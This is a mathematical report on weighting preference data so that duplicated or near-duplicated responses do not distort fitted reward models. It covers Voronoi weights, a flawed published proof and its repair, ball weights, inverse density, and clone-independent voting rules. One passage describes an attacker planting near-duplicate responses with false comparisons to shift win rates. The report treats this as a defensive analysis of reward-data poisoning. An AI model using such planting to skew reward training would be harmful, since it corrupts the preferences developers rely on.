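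The expression in brackets is the standard objective with a penalty of $\lambda m$ instead of $\lambda$. Both fits give the same rankings, but the weighted fit shrinks the rewards more. To get the same rewards, a developer has to divide the standard fit's $\lambda$ by $m$, the number of responses, before using it in the weighted fit. For a thousand responses, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 becomes 0.0001.

In the earlier example with two responses, if $a$ beats $b$ 90% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the standard fit gives a gap of 1.54 and the weighted fit gives 1.24. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 in the weighted fit restores the gap to 1.54.

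With the weighted penalty, exact copies of $b$ don't widen the gap between these two responses, as they did in the standard fit. The balance equation for the two responses reduces to $0.9 - \sigma(g) = \lambda g$, where $g$ is the gap. The equation doesn't contain the weights or the number of exact copies, so the gap remains 1.54 whether there is one version of $b$ or nine.

### An estimate for the whole response space

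The weighted objective can also be read as an estimate of what the standard fit would do with every possible response in the dataset. Draw two points independently and uniformly from $S$, and replace each by the nearest response for which there are data. The chance of ending up with $x$ and then $y$ is $w(x)w(y)$, the factor that multiplies their term in the likelihood. Writing $\hat u$ for the response nearest to $u$, Procaccia and colleagues show that the objective equals

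$$-\frac{1}{|S|^2}\int_S\!\int_S p_D(\hat u \succ \hat v)\,\log \sigma\big(r(\hat u)-r(\hat v)\big)\,du\,dv + \frac{\lambda}{2|S|}\int_S r(\hat u)^2\,du ,$$

with an average over the nearest responses where several tie.

The weighted average win rate therefore estimates how often a response would beat one drawn at random from $S$. Duplicates have little effect on this estimate because its target does not depend on the dataset, and adding them hardly changes which data represent which part of the space.

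Continuity limits the error of this estimate. Replacing an opponent with a response at distance $d$ changes a win rate by at most $Kd/4$, so the error is at most $K/4$ times the average distance from a random point to the nearest response. With 100 evenly spaced responses on a segment of length 1, that average distance is 0.0025. If $K$ is 5, the error is at most about 0.3 percentage points.

Three corners of a square represent the square much less well. A random point lies about 0.46 from the nearest corner, and the bound for $K = 5$ is 58 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. In high-dimensional spaces, most points are far from every response, so the estimate depends heavily on how the developer chooses $S$. Stability under duplication requires only that the estimate stay nearly the same when a copy is added, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

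### The published proof

Procaccia and colleagues' theorem assumes that annotators' scores are continuous with constant $K$. Let $x'$ be a new response within distance $\epsilon$ of an existing response $x$. Their proof turns the original fit into the enlarged one in three steps:

1. Keep the original responses, but change their weights. Response $x$ gets the combined weight that $x$ and $x'$ will have in the enlarged set, and every other response gets its new weight.
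2. Split $x$ into two identical responses with the weights of $x$ and $x'$. Both have the win rates of $x$.
3. Replace the win rates of the second copy by the true win rates of $x'$.

On the unit square, the first step changes the weights from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.42. The second step splits the 0.42 into 0.025 and 0.395.

The split in the second step changes no reward because, as explained above, clones with the same win rates act as one response with their combined weight. The first and third steps change the objective by an amount of order $\epsilon$. The change is this small in the first step because the cell boundaries move only slightly, and in the third because each win rate changes by at most $K\epsilon/4$.

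The proof must then show that a small change in the objective causes only a small change in the rewards that minimize it. For this, Procaccia and colleagues use the curvature that the penalty gives the objective. If $f$ is the objective, $\hat r$ its minimizer and $w_{\min}$ the smallest weight in the set, then for any other rewards $r$

$$f(r) - f(\hat r) \ge \frac{\lambda\, w_{\min}}{2}\sum_x \big(r(x)-\hat r(x)\big)^2 .$$

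Rewards that come within $h$ of the minimum can therefore differ from the fitted ones by at most $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda w_{\min})}$. Since $h$ is of order $\epsilon$, every reward changes by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Under this bound, halving the tolerance $\delta$ requires a near-duplicate four times as close.

### Where the last step fails

In the third step, the objective covers the enlarged set, so $w_{\min}$ should be the smallest weight in that set. The proof in both the preprint and Procaccia and colleagues' ICML version instead uses the smallest weight in the original set. The original weights do not depend on $\epsilon$, but those in the enlarged set can approach zero as the near-duplicate gets closer.

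This happens in the square when the near-duplicate lies on the top edge at distance $\epsilon$ from (1,1). The weight of (1,1) is then $\epsilon/4$, so the correct bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon/(\lambda\epsilon/4)} = 2/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which does not shrink as the near-duplicate approaches (1,1).

A near-duplicate on the diagonal is worse. If it lies at distance $\epsilon$ from (1,1) in the direction of (0,0), then (1,1) keeps only a small triangle in the corner with area $\epsilon^2/4$. At a distance of 0.01, its weight is 0.000025, whereas the published step would use 0.25. The corrected bound grows as the copy gets closer, so the step fails to prove the theorem, although the theorem is true.

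### A shorter proof

The following derivation is original to this report. It compares the balance equations of the two fits at the response whose reward changed most. The balance equation has no factor $w(x)$ in front, so a tiny weight causes no problem.

Let $w$ and $r$ be the weights and rewards before the addition, and $w'$ and $r'$ those after it. Let $\tilde w$ be the merged weights, which add the weight of $x'$ to that of $x$ and otherwise equal $w'$. The total absolute change in merged weights is

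$$\Delta = \sum_y |\tilde w(y) - w(y)| ,$$

where the sum runs over the original responses. For the near-duplicate at (0.9,1), $\Delta$ is 0.035 + 0.010 + 0.045, or 0.090.

To compare the fits on the same set, we give $x'$ the old reward of $x$, which is what the old fit would assign to an exact clone. Let $z$ be the response whose reward changed most, and suppose it rose by $e$. (The argument for a fall is the same with the signs reversed.) No other reward rose by more than $e$, so the reward of $z$ minus that of any other response is at least as large as before, and so is every fitted win rate of $z$.

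If $z$ is an original response, subtracting its old balance equation from its new one and dropping the increase in its fitted win rates gives

$$\lambda e \le \sum_y \big(\tilde w(y)-w(y)\big)\Big[p^*(z \succ y) - \sigma\big(r(z)-r(y)\big)\Big] + w'(x')\Big[p^*(z \succ x') - p^*(z \succ x)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the old fit's error on the comparison between $z$ and $y$. It lies between −1 and 1, so the whole sum is at most $\Delta$. The second bracket is at most $K\epsilon/4$ by continuity, and the weight in front of it is at most 1.

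If $z$ is $x'$ itself, its win rates differ from those of $x$ by at most $K\epsilon/4$ against each opponent. The opponents' weights sum to 1, so the same total applies. In both cases, every original response $y$ satisfies

$$|r'(y)-r(y)| \le \frac{\Delta + K\epsilon/4}{\lambda} .$$

Robustness also requires $x$ and $x'$ to receive similar rewards. In the new fit, the right sides of their equations are the same function of the reward, with slope at least $\lambda$, and the left sides differ by at most $K\epsilon/4$. Their rewards therefore differ by at most $K\epsilon/(4\lambda)$.

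The last step is to show that $\Delta$ shrinks with $\epsilon$. A point of $S$ can leave another response's cell only if $x'$ is closer to it than that response is. Since $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the point can be at most $\epsilon$ farther from $x$ than from that response. Such points form a thin band along the boundary of the cell of $x$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the band shrinks to the boundary, which has no volume, so $\Delta$ also approaches zero. This completes the proof.

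When $S$ is bounded, the band's thickness next to the cell of a response $y$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the diameter of $S$, divided by the distance between $x$ and $y$. So the change in the rewards is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, which improves on the published $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ bound. Because the bound on thickness grows as $y$ gets closer to $x$, a near-duplicate has to be closer to $x$ when $x$ already has close neighbours that annotators judge differently.

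### Checking the bound

In the three-type example on the square, suppose again that annotators score the near-duplicate at (0.9,1) exactly as they score $c$. Then only the change in weights matters, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is $0.090/0.1 = 0.90$. Solving the balance equations shows that the largest actual change is about 0.03, in the reward of $b$.

The bound is loose mainly because it allows the old fit's errors to be as large as 1. In this example the largest error is about 0.13, and using that value reduces the bound to 0.12. If the old fit matched every win rate exactly, changing the weights would have no effect.

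A definite guarantee requires the near-duplicate to be closer to $c$. On the square, with $K = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weighted fit meets a tolerance of 0.06 for every near-duplicate within about 0.002 of $c$. The standard fit failed at this tolerance even for an exact copy of $c$.

### Many near-duplicates at once

The definition of robustness covers only one addition at a time, but the shorter proof also works for any number of near-duplicates. If every new response lies within $\epsilon$ of some original, we can merge its weight with that of the original. A comparison may now involve two new responses, which doubles the possible change in a win rate, so the bound becomes $(\Delta + K\epsilon/2)/\lambda$. $\Delta$ remains small because the copies can only take over points in the thin bands along the original boundaries.

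This depends on a group's total weight staying stable when more near-duplicates are added to it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, call this property class continuity. They argue that it is too strong, because combined with a symmetry condition it forces some very similar responses to have quite different weights. For the rewards, though, the bound depends only on each group's total weight.

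On the unit square, a thousand near-duplicates within 0.01 of $c$ could raise the combined weight of $c$ and its copies from 0.375 to at most about 0.382. With $K = 5$, response $a$ keeps its lead over $b$ even if annotators' scores for the copies differ from those for $c$ by as much as continuity allows. The copies would make up more than 99% of the dataset, so $b$ would win easily in the standard fit.

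The guarantee does not cover datasets that are biased because they leave out whole kinds of answer. Procaccia and colleagues overstate it in a summary for general readers, where they write that their method "will give the same result" even when people see a biased set of answers. If the square example contained only $a$ and $b$, the weighted fit with a negligible penalty would put $a$ ahead by 0.57. Adding $c$, which is not a near-duplicate of either, reduces that lead to 0.07.

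### When the penalty is small

The bound has $\lambda$ in the denominator, so a smaller penalty makes it weaker. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a near-duplicate on the square has to lie within about 0.0002 of $c$, instead of 0.002, for the same guarantee. The rescaling for equal weights can require a much smaller penalty. To give a thousand responses the same rewards as a standard fit with $\lambda = 0.1$, a developer needs a weighted penalty of 0.0001, which makes the bound 10,000 times $\Delta + K\epsilon/4$.

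This does not mean that the rewards actually become so unstable. The proof above discards the increase in the fitted win rates of $z$, and keeping it gives a second bound. Let $s$ be the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of gaps that occur in the two fits. Comparing the response whose reward rose most with the one whose reward rose least, or fell most, shows that no gap between two rewards changes by more than

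$$\frac{2\,(\Delta + K\epsilon/4)}{\lambda + s} .$$

If no gap exceeds 2 in either fit, $s$ is at least 0.105. Any gap then changes by at most about $19(\Delta + K\epsilon/4)$, however small the penalty is. In the three-type example on the square, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to almost zero raises the largest change in any reward only from 0.03 to about 0.045.

The second bound is weak when annotators are nearly unanimous. The fitted gaps are then large and the logistic function is almost flat (at a gap of 7, its slope is below 0.001), so a tiny change in a win rate can correspond to a large change in reward. Only the penalty then provides a useful bound, and a developer who makes the penalty very small loses most of the guarantee.

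## Are there better ways to set the weights?

Other weightings divide weight more evenly among near-duplicates than Voronoi weights do. But no weighting can always treat near-duplicates alike and also keep the group's total weight fixed, and the rewards depend on that total. The best-developed alternative comes from Berriaud and Wattenhofer, who designed it for combining the tasks of a benchmark into one score. In a reward fit, their weights would keep the rewards stable only up to an error that grows with the radius within which responses share weight.

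### The objection to Voronoi weights

Suppose three responses are at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of the unit square, and a copy of the one at (1,1) moves towards it along the top edge. As the copy approaches, the original's weight shrinks towards zero and the copy's approaches 0.375. When they coincide, they tie for every point in their cell, so each has a weight of 0.1875.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to the jump and to the unequal weights just before it. Neither affects the robustness theorem, which assumes representative data and requires only that the pair's total weight stay stable.

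With real data, the uneven split can make estimated win rates much less precise. Suppose annotators have compared the original with each opponent 1,000 times and the copy only 10 times. With the copy at (0.9,1), the original has 6% of the pair's weight and the copy has 94%. For an opponent that wins about half the time, the standard error of its win rate against the pair is then about 15 percentage points. Dividing the weight equally would reduce the error to 8 points, and dividing in proportion to the number of comparisons would reduce it to 1.6.

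An attacker could also plant false comparisons. In the three-type example, $a$ beats $c$ 45% of the time. If someone adds a copy of $c$ at (0.9,1) with comparisons that $a$ always wins, the weighted win rate of $a$ against the pair rises to 97%. With equal weights it would rise to 73%. Equal weights make the attack harder but don't stop it, since ten planted copies would still leave the original with only one eleventh of the group's weight.

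A third response can lose weight as well. In another of Berriaud and Wattenhofer's layouts, three responses lie close together on the bottom edge of the square, at $(0.5-\delta, 0)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5+\delta, 0)$. The outer two have weights of nearly 1/2 each. If a fourth response is added at $(0.5, \delta)$, it gets about 3/4 of the weight and the outer two drop to about 1/8 each, however small $\delta$ is.

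Voronoi weights also depend on the space $S$. On the segment from 0 to 1, responses at 0.2 and 0.6 have weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer extends the segment to 2, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, although neither response has moved.

### Five requirements

A benchmark such as GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, may contain several similar tasks. Counting each one fully favours models that happen to be good at that kind of task. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore look for weights that depend on the distances between tasks, and propose five requirements. In terms of responses, they are:

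1. Positivity: every response has a weight above zero.
2. Symmetry: if swapping responses around leaves all the distances between them unchanged, the swapped responses have equal weights. Two responses on their own must therefore have 1/2 each.
3. Fairness: responses that are close enough together have nearly equal weights.
4. Continuity: moving every response slightly changes each weight only slightly.
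5. Locality: adding a near-duplicate of $x$ has almost no effect on the weight of any response at distance $\alpha$ or more from $x$.

In the last three, "close enough" must not depend on where the other responses lie, although for continuity it may depend on how many there are. Procaccia and colleagues' definition of robustness is more lenient, because the required distance can differ between sets of responses.

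Voronoi weights satisfy positivity and, as far as Berriaud and Wattenhofer can tell, locality, but they fail fairness and continuity. They satisfy symmetry only for rearrangements that also map $S$ onto itself, which is why the two responses on the segment could have weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why fairness conflicts with stable totals

None of the five requirements is that a group's total weight must stay stable when the group gains a member. Berriaud and Wattenhofer deliberately left this out because of an example with four points in three-dimensional space. One point lies at the origin, and the other three form a tiny cluster at a distance of about 1 from it.

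Suppose first that the three cluster points form an equilateral triangle facing the origin. By symmetry, they have equal weights. As the triangle shrinks, the layout approaches two single points, which must each have weight 1/2. If group totals are stable, the cluster's total weight approaches 1/2 and the weight of each of its points approaches 1/6.

If two of the cluster's points are instead much closer to each other than to the third, stable totals require the close pair to have almost the same combined weight as a single point in its place. Replacing the pair with that point would leave the origin and two cluster points in symmetric positions. The weights of those two cluster points approach 1/4 each as the cluster shrinks. The third point therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the members of the close pair have 1/8 each.

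We can make both clusters as small as we like, so the four points of one layout can lie arbitrarily close to those of the other. Yet one point's weight is 1/6 in the first layout and 1/4 in the second, which violates continuity. Neighbours in the second layout have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, which violates fairness. So a weighting that satisfies symmetry has to give up either stable totals or fairness.

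Berriaud and Wattenhofer do not keep a cluster's total weight stable, because they worry that in an adversarial setting, carefully placed near-duplicates could take all the weight from the originals. For a reward fit on representative data, keeping the total stable is the better choice, since the rewards depend on it.

### Weights from overlapping balls

To satisfy all five requirements, Berriaud and Wattenhofer draw a ball of radius $r$ around each response. They treat every point inside at least one ball as a voter, who divides one vote equally among all the responses within distance $r$. A response's weight is its share of the total vote:

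$$g_r(x) = \frac{1}{V}\int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{c(z)} .$$

Here $B_r(x)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, $c(z)$ is the number of responses within $r$ of the point $z$, and $V$ is the volume the balls cover together. With Voronoi cells, each point's whole vote goes to the nearest response, so a tiny difference in distance can decide which response gets it. This method splits the vote among all responses within $r$ of the point. The developer has to choose $r$ instead of $S$.

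Suppose two responses lie at 0.2 and 0.6 on the line, and $r = 0.1$. Their balls are separate segments of length 0.2, so each response has weight 1/2. If we add a near-duplicate at 0.62, its ball runs from 0.52 to 0.72 and overlaps the ball around 0.6 over a length of 0.18. Each response in the pair gets the 0.02 that only its ball covers plus half of the overlap, which makes 0.11. The three balls together cover 0.42, so the weights are 0.11/0.42 ≈ 0.262 for each response in the pair and 0.2/0.42 ≈ 0.476 for the response at 0.2. If the added response were an exact copy of the one at 0.6, those two would have weight 1/4 each and the response at 0.2 would have weight 1/2.

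The next table repeats the sliding copy on the square, with $r = 0.2$ for the ball weights.

| Position of the copy | Voronoi: original | Voronoi: copy | Balls: original | Balls: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9,1) | 0.025 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| (0.99,1) | 0.0025 | 0.377 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| (1,1) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The ball weights stay equal and don't jump. The pair's total is fairly stable too, at 0.397, 0.340 and 0.333, compared with 0.333 for (1,1) alone. In the three-type example, $b$ overtakes $a$ when versions of $c$ hold more than 42.5% of the weight, so $a$ stays first with a copy at (0.9,1).

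The result depends on the radius $r$. If $r$ is less than half the smallest distance between responses, no balls overlap and every response has the same weight. The fit then gives the same ranking as the standard fit, and near-duplicates count in full. If $r$ is very large, every ball covers almost the same region and the weights again become equal. An exact copy of $c$ would then bring the share of $c$ to nearly one half, and $b$ would win. A useful radius is much larger than the distance between near-duplicates and much smaller than the distance between different answers.

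Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that for every $r > 0$, the ball weights satisfy all five requirements in Euclidean space, with $\alpha = 2r$. Among $m$ responses, no weight is below $1/m^2$. They also prove that the requirements still hold if a developer averages the weights over a range of radii up to some maximum, with $\alpha$ equal to twice that maximum. The weights then don't depend on a single radius, but small radii miss some near-duplicates. On the line, averaging over all radii from 0 to 0.1 gives the response at 0.2 a weight of 0.435 instead of 0.476, partly because 0.6 and 0.62 count as unrelated at radii below 0.01.

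### Many dimensions

The proof shows that the weights of two responses a small distance $d$ apart differ by at most $4dn/r$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. A near-duplicate at distance $d$ also changes the weight of a response at least $2r$ away by at most this amount. Text embeddings often have more than a thousand dimensions, so both bounds are useful only for extremely close copies.

The dependence on $n$ is real, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface and a small shift moves much of it outside the other ball. For large $n$, two balls of radius $r$ at distance $d$ share a fraction of about

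$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2r}\right)$$

of their volume, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the plane, balls of radius 0.5 at distance 0.05 share 94% of their volume. In 1,536 dimensions they share 5%, so the two responses count almost fully as separate. To make them share half, the developer would need a radius of about 1.45. A radius that looks generous on paper may therefore discount hardly anything, and it makes more sense to set $r$ from the overlap wanted at a given distance.

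### Computing the ball weights

An exact calculation may involve up to $2^m$ regions, one for each combination of overlapping balls. Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling instead. For each response $x$, they draw $k$ points uniformly from its ball, count the responses within $r$ of each point, and average the reciprocals of the counts. They then divide each average by the sum of all the averages to get the weights.

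To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every weight with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

$$k \ge \frac{(m^2-1)^2}{2\varepsilon^2 m^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

points per response. The number does not depend on the dimension, but it grows roughly with $m^2$. For 100 responses, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, it is about 415 million points per response, although 0.01 is as large as the average weight. The formula has to cover the worst case, in which all the balls nearly coincide and the sum of the averages is close to 1. When few balls overlap, the sum is close to 100, and 10,000 points per response already bring the typical error down to about 0.0001 or less.

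If the developer needs only one response's weight, a second algorithm estimates the volume of all the balls together and takes time proportional to $m$. Averaging over radii multiplies the work. Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest reducing it by reusing samples, since a point drawn uniformly from a large ball is also a uniform sample from any smaller ball with the same centre that contains the point. They leave a rigorous analysis for later. Reusing samples will rarely help in high dimensions, because the chance that a point also falls in a ball with a 1% smaller radius is $0.99^n$, or about 2 in 10 million for 1,536 dimensions.

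### What the ball weights would guarantee for rewards

The balance equation shows what Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights would do in a reward fit, which they do not study. If we add a near-duplicate $x'$ of a response $x$ and merge their weights, then by locality the weights of responses at least $2r$ from $x$ barely change. Responses closer than $2r$ can still lose weight to the pair, no matter how close $x'$ is to $x$.

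On the line with $r = 0.1$, place $z$ at 0.2, $x$ at 0.60 and $y$ at 0.64. The weights are 0.455 for $z$ and 0.273 each for $x$ and $y$. Adding an exact copy of $x$ leaves the weight of $z$ unchanged, but the combined weight of $x$ and its copy rises to 0.333 and the weight of $y$ falls to 0.212. This is because $y$'s share of each vote in the region where the balls overlap falls from half to a third.

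Suppose that all annotators share the same scores, that $x$ beats each of the others 60% of the time, and that $y$ and $z$ are equally good. With a negligible penalty, the gaps between rewards stay correct. But the weighted average of the rewards must be zero, so the extra weight on $x$ lowers every reward by about 0.025. Making the near-duplicate closer does not reduce this shift, so ball weights do not meet Procaccia and colleagues' definition of robustness. In a mixed population, the gaps can also change.

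The error is limited, though. Moving weight from $y$ to $x$ affects the fit only to the extent that the old fit's errors on the two responses differ. If $y$ lies within $2r$ of $x$, continuity with constant $K$ limits the difference between their true win rates against any opponent to $Kr/2$. It also limits the difference between their fitted rewards to $Kr/(2\lambda)$, and so the difference between their fitted win rates to $Kr/(8\lambda)$. Let $T$ be the total change in weight among the responses within $2r$ of $x$, leaving out $x$ itself. As the near-duplicate approaches $x$, the argument used for Voronoi weights then bounds the change in every reward by

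$$\frac{T}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{Kr}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{4\lambda}\right).$$

With $K = 5$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $r = 0.005$ and $T = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.02. If $x$ has no neighbour within $2r$, $T$ is zero and the ball weights are as robust as Voronoi weights. The error therefore has the same source as the error from merging all responses within a threshold. The ball weights avoid the threshold's sudden jumps, but with either method a smaller radius reduces the error and also catches fewer near-duplicates.

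The layout on the bottom edge does little harm to a Voronoi-weighted fit for the same reason. The outer responses lose most of their weight, but that weight goes to a response that annotators judge almost identically.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, including Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, still presents Voronoi weights as the remedy. It states a stronger robustness requirement, that one distance $\epsilon$ must work for every set of responses. Neither the published proof nor the shorter one establishes this, because both let $\epsilon$ depend on the set. The survey also stresses that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance and space $S$. Ball weights remove the need to choose $S$ but still depend on the embedding and distance, and *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) argues that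 closeness in meaning and closeness in preference can differ.

A developer who mainly worries about noisy or planted comparisons could keep the Voronoi weights, which set how much each region of $S$ counts, and estimate the win rates of near-duplicates from their pooled comparisons. Then 10 votes on a copy could not displace 1,000 on the original. Pooling would bring back an error on the order of the pooling distance, and an attacker who could plant enough false votes could still shift the win rates.

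### Inverse density

Statisticians have long reweighted samples that over-represent some regions. In importance weighting, a sample drawn with probability density $p$ stands in for one with density $q$ if each point has the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

If the target $q$ is uniform, the weight is inversely proportional to the local density. In practice $p$ is unknown, and a common estimate adds up a similarity function $\kappa$ over the sample, which gives

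$$w(x) \propto \frac{1}{\sum_y \kappa(x,y)} .$$

Two exact copies that are far from everything else then share one response's weight equally.

Ball weights are closely related to this formula. If $\kappa(x,y)$ is the fraction of the ball around $x$ that also lies in the ball around $y$, the sum is the average number of responses whose balls contain a given point in the ball around $x$. Inverse density takes the reciprocal of that average, whereas ball weights average the reciprocals. Before normalization, each response in the pair at 0.6 and 0.62 gets 0.526 from inverse density and 0.55 from ball weights. Inverse density takes much less computation because it needs only the distances between pairs and no sampling.

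It loses locality. Suppose that $b$ is similar to both $a$ and $c$, that $a$ and $c$ are not similar to each other, and that $z$ is far from all three. If $\kappa$ is 1 for similar responses and 0 for others, the weights of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $z$ before normalization are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so $z$ has 42.9% of the total. Adding an exact copy of $b$ lowers the weights of $a$ and $c$ to 1/3 and gives $b$ and its copy 1/4 each, which raises the share of $z$ to 46.2%. With ball weights, the share of $z$ would not change, because an exact copy covers no new volume.

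Density estimates also become unreliable in high dimensions, and importance weighting assumes that the sample is random. Berriaud and Wattenhofer don't assume this, because someone may have chosen the near-duplicates on purpose.

### Related sequences in biology

Biologists face the same problem with proteins. *A phylogenetic approach for weighting genetic sequences* explains that a database may hold many closely related sequences from humans and their near relatives but few from distant species. Counting them all equally would treat sequences that are similar because of shared ancestry as independent evidence.

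A popular remedy is inverse density with a fixed threshold. *Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction* gives sequence $n$ the weight

$$\omega_n = \frac{1}{m_n},$$

where $m_n$ is the number of sequences, including $n$ itself, that match it at 80% or more of their positions. The sum of the weights is known as the effective number of sequences. This is the formula from the example with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $z$, so it has the same fault.

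Another scheme, by Henikoff and Henikoff, needs no threshold. It aligns the sequences and scores them one position at a time. If $r$ different characters occur at a position and a sequence's character occurs $d$ times, the sequence scores $1/(rd)$. Its weight is its average score over all positions. If three sequences have an A at a position and one has a C, each A scores 1/6 and the C scores 1/2. Copying a sequence with an A reduces each A's score to 1/8, but the four A's still total 1/2, and the C's score doesn't change. The copied sequence and its twin together score 1/4, up from 1/6, while the other two sequences with an A each drop from 1/6 to 1/8, much as $x$ gained weight and $y$ lost it under ball weights. Answers in ordinary prose have no aligned positions, so a developer would first have to describe them by a list of features.

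Correcting for redundancy is reasonable in principle, but experience in biology suggests that it doesn't guarantee better predictions. The CCMgen paper reports that its reweighting strategy has been found to improve predictions of which parts of a protein touch. *Phylogenetic Weighting Does Little to Improve the Accuracy of Evolutionary Coupling Analyses* reaches the opposite conclusion in its title for the same general kind of analysis, and notes that the right threshold isn't known in advance.

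### Recent methods that weight preference data

Several recent training methods also use unequal weights, but for other purposes. *SSPO (2026)* comes closest to similarity weighting. It trains a neural network to solve combinatorial problems, for which the network proposes several solutions at once. To judge solution $i$, the method compares its cost with a weighted average of the others' costs, in which solution $j$ has the weight

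$$w_{ij} = \frac{1 - S_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne i} (1 - S_{ik})} .$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two solutions' embeddings, from 0 to 1, so an exact copy of $i$ has no weight in the average used to judge $i$.

This does not protect against copies among the other solutions, because the formula never compares those with one another. If $i$, $j$ and $k$ are completely dissimilar, $j$ and $k$ each have weight 1/2. Adding a copy of $j$ gives $j$, its copy and $k$ a weight of 1/3 each, so the two versions of $j$ together have 2/3. A reward fit that used this rule would have the same problem as the standard fit, because the harm in the three-type example came from a second copy of an opponent.

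Two other methods reweight the pairs used to train reward models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this because preference data are noisy, mix many sources and often come from language-model judges. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does it to remove biases such as a preference for long answers. The longer response wins only 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, but reward models trained on them learn a strong link between length and reward. The *Patterning in Practice* method measures how changing each pair's weight affects the trained model's properties, then chooses weights that reduce the bias and retrains the model.

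Neither aim limits the total weight of a group of near-duplicates. A thousand paraphrases of one short, accurate answer are neither noisy nor biased towards length, so they might keep their full weight under both methods. But Voronoi weights would not correct a preference for length found throughout the dataset.

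## Can a ranking resist duplicates without a similarity measure?

A ranking can resist exact duplicates without a similarity measure. An exact copy has the same win rates as the original, and some rules for combining win rates give the same result whether a response appears once or many times. A few of these rules also tolerate close near-duplicates, but they return an order or a random choice instead of stable rewards. Modelling each type of annotator separately would remove the cause of the problem, but it requires several judgments from each annotator. Clustering responses or balancing the comparisons also works, but both usually need a similarity measure.

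### Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule

Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are both independent of clones, and both work from head-to-head majorities. For preference data, the win rate can replace the share of voters. In the three-type example, the majorities are 63.9% for $a$ over $b$ and for $b$ over $c$, and 54.9% for $c$ over $a$.

Ranked pairs turns these majorities into an order in two steps:

1. Sort the majorities from largest to smallest.
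2. Accept each in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

The rule accepts $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, then rejects $c$ over $a$, so the order is $a, b, c$. With an exact copy of $c$ added, $b$ beats each version of $c$ with a majority of 63.9%, and each version of $c$ beats $a$ with a majority of 54.9%. The rule accepts both majorities for $b$ over $c$ and rejects both for $c$ over $a$, so $a$ still wins.

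Schulze's rule compares chains of pairwise wins. A chain's strength is that of its weakest win, and $x$ ranks above $y$ if the strongest chain from $x$ to $y$ is stronger than the strongest chain from $y$ to $x$. The direct win of $a$ over $b$ has strength 63.9%. The strongest chain from $b$ to $a$ goes through $c$ and has strength 54.9%, so $a$ ranks above $b$. The same comparison puts both $a$ and $b$ above $c$. A copy of $c$ adds chains but no stronger ones, so $a$ still wins.

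Near-duplicates of $c$ do not change the winner either, if they are close enough. If each win rate of the new response is within 4.4 percentage points of the corresponding rate for $c$, every majority for $b$ over a version of $c$ is still larger than every majority for a version of $c$ over $a$, and $a$ wins under both rules. Under the continuity assumption with $K = 5$, this covers all near-duplicates within a distance of 0.035. The standard fit, by contrast, ranks $b$ first for all of them.

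Independence of clones and composition consistency offer no guarantee once a clone carries even slight noise, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out, but ranked pairs does better than these requirements guarantee on representative data. If no two majorities are equal and none is exactly 50%, adding a sufficiently close near-duplicate leaves the order of the other responses unchanged. The majority between the two near-duplicates is then the smallest of all, so the rule considers it last. Until then, each majority involving one of them has a close match involving the other, and the rule treats both alike. How close the near-duplicate must be depends on the gaps between majorities, which may be tiny in a large set of responses.

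The main drawback of both rules is that they need enough data to estimate win rates reliably for most pairs, which chatbot training rarely provides. Even in the three-type example, with 100 comparisons per pair, chance errors would make the ranked pairs rule pick the wrong winner about one time in six. Computation is a smaller problem, since finding the strongest chains takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of responses.

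Neither rule scores responses outside the dataset, but RLHF needs a score for every new answer the language model writes. A developer could train a network to imitate the ranking, but the network's errors would again depend on which responses were common in its training data.

### Maximal lotteries

Another approach treats choosing a response as a game between two players. Each names a response, a random annotator compares the two, and the player whose response wins gets a point. When preferences form a cycle, an opponent can beat any fixed choice, so each player does best to choose at random. A maximal lottery is a mixture of responses that no response beats more than half the time. According to *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and researchers in several fields have rediscovered it since.

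For three responses in a cycle, the share of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins above 50% are 13.9 points for $a$ over $b$, 13.9 for $b$ over $c$ and 4.9 for $c$ over $a$. The shares are therefore

$$\frac{0.139}{0.328} \approx 0.425 \text{ for } a, \qquad \frac{0.049}{0.328} \approx 0.151 \text{ for } b, \qquad \frac{0.139}{0.328} \approx 0.425 \text{ for } c .$$

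An opponent who always names $a$ gains 13.9 points when the lottery draws $b$ and loses 4.9 when it draws $c$. Weighted by the lottery's shares, both come to 2.1 points, so $a$ wins exactly half the time.

The share of $c$, 42.5%, is also the threshold at which $b$ overtook $a$ in the standard fit. At that share, $a$ and $b$ have equal average win rates, as they must in the equilibrium. The lottery in effect weights the opponents using only the win rates, whereas Voronoi weights are computed from the embeddings.

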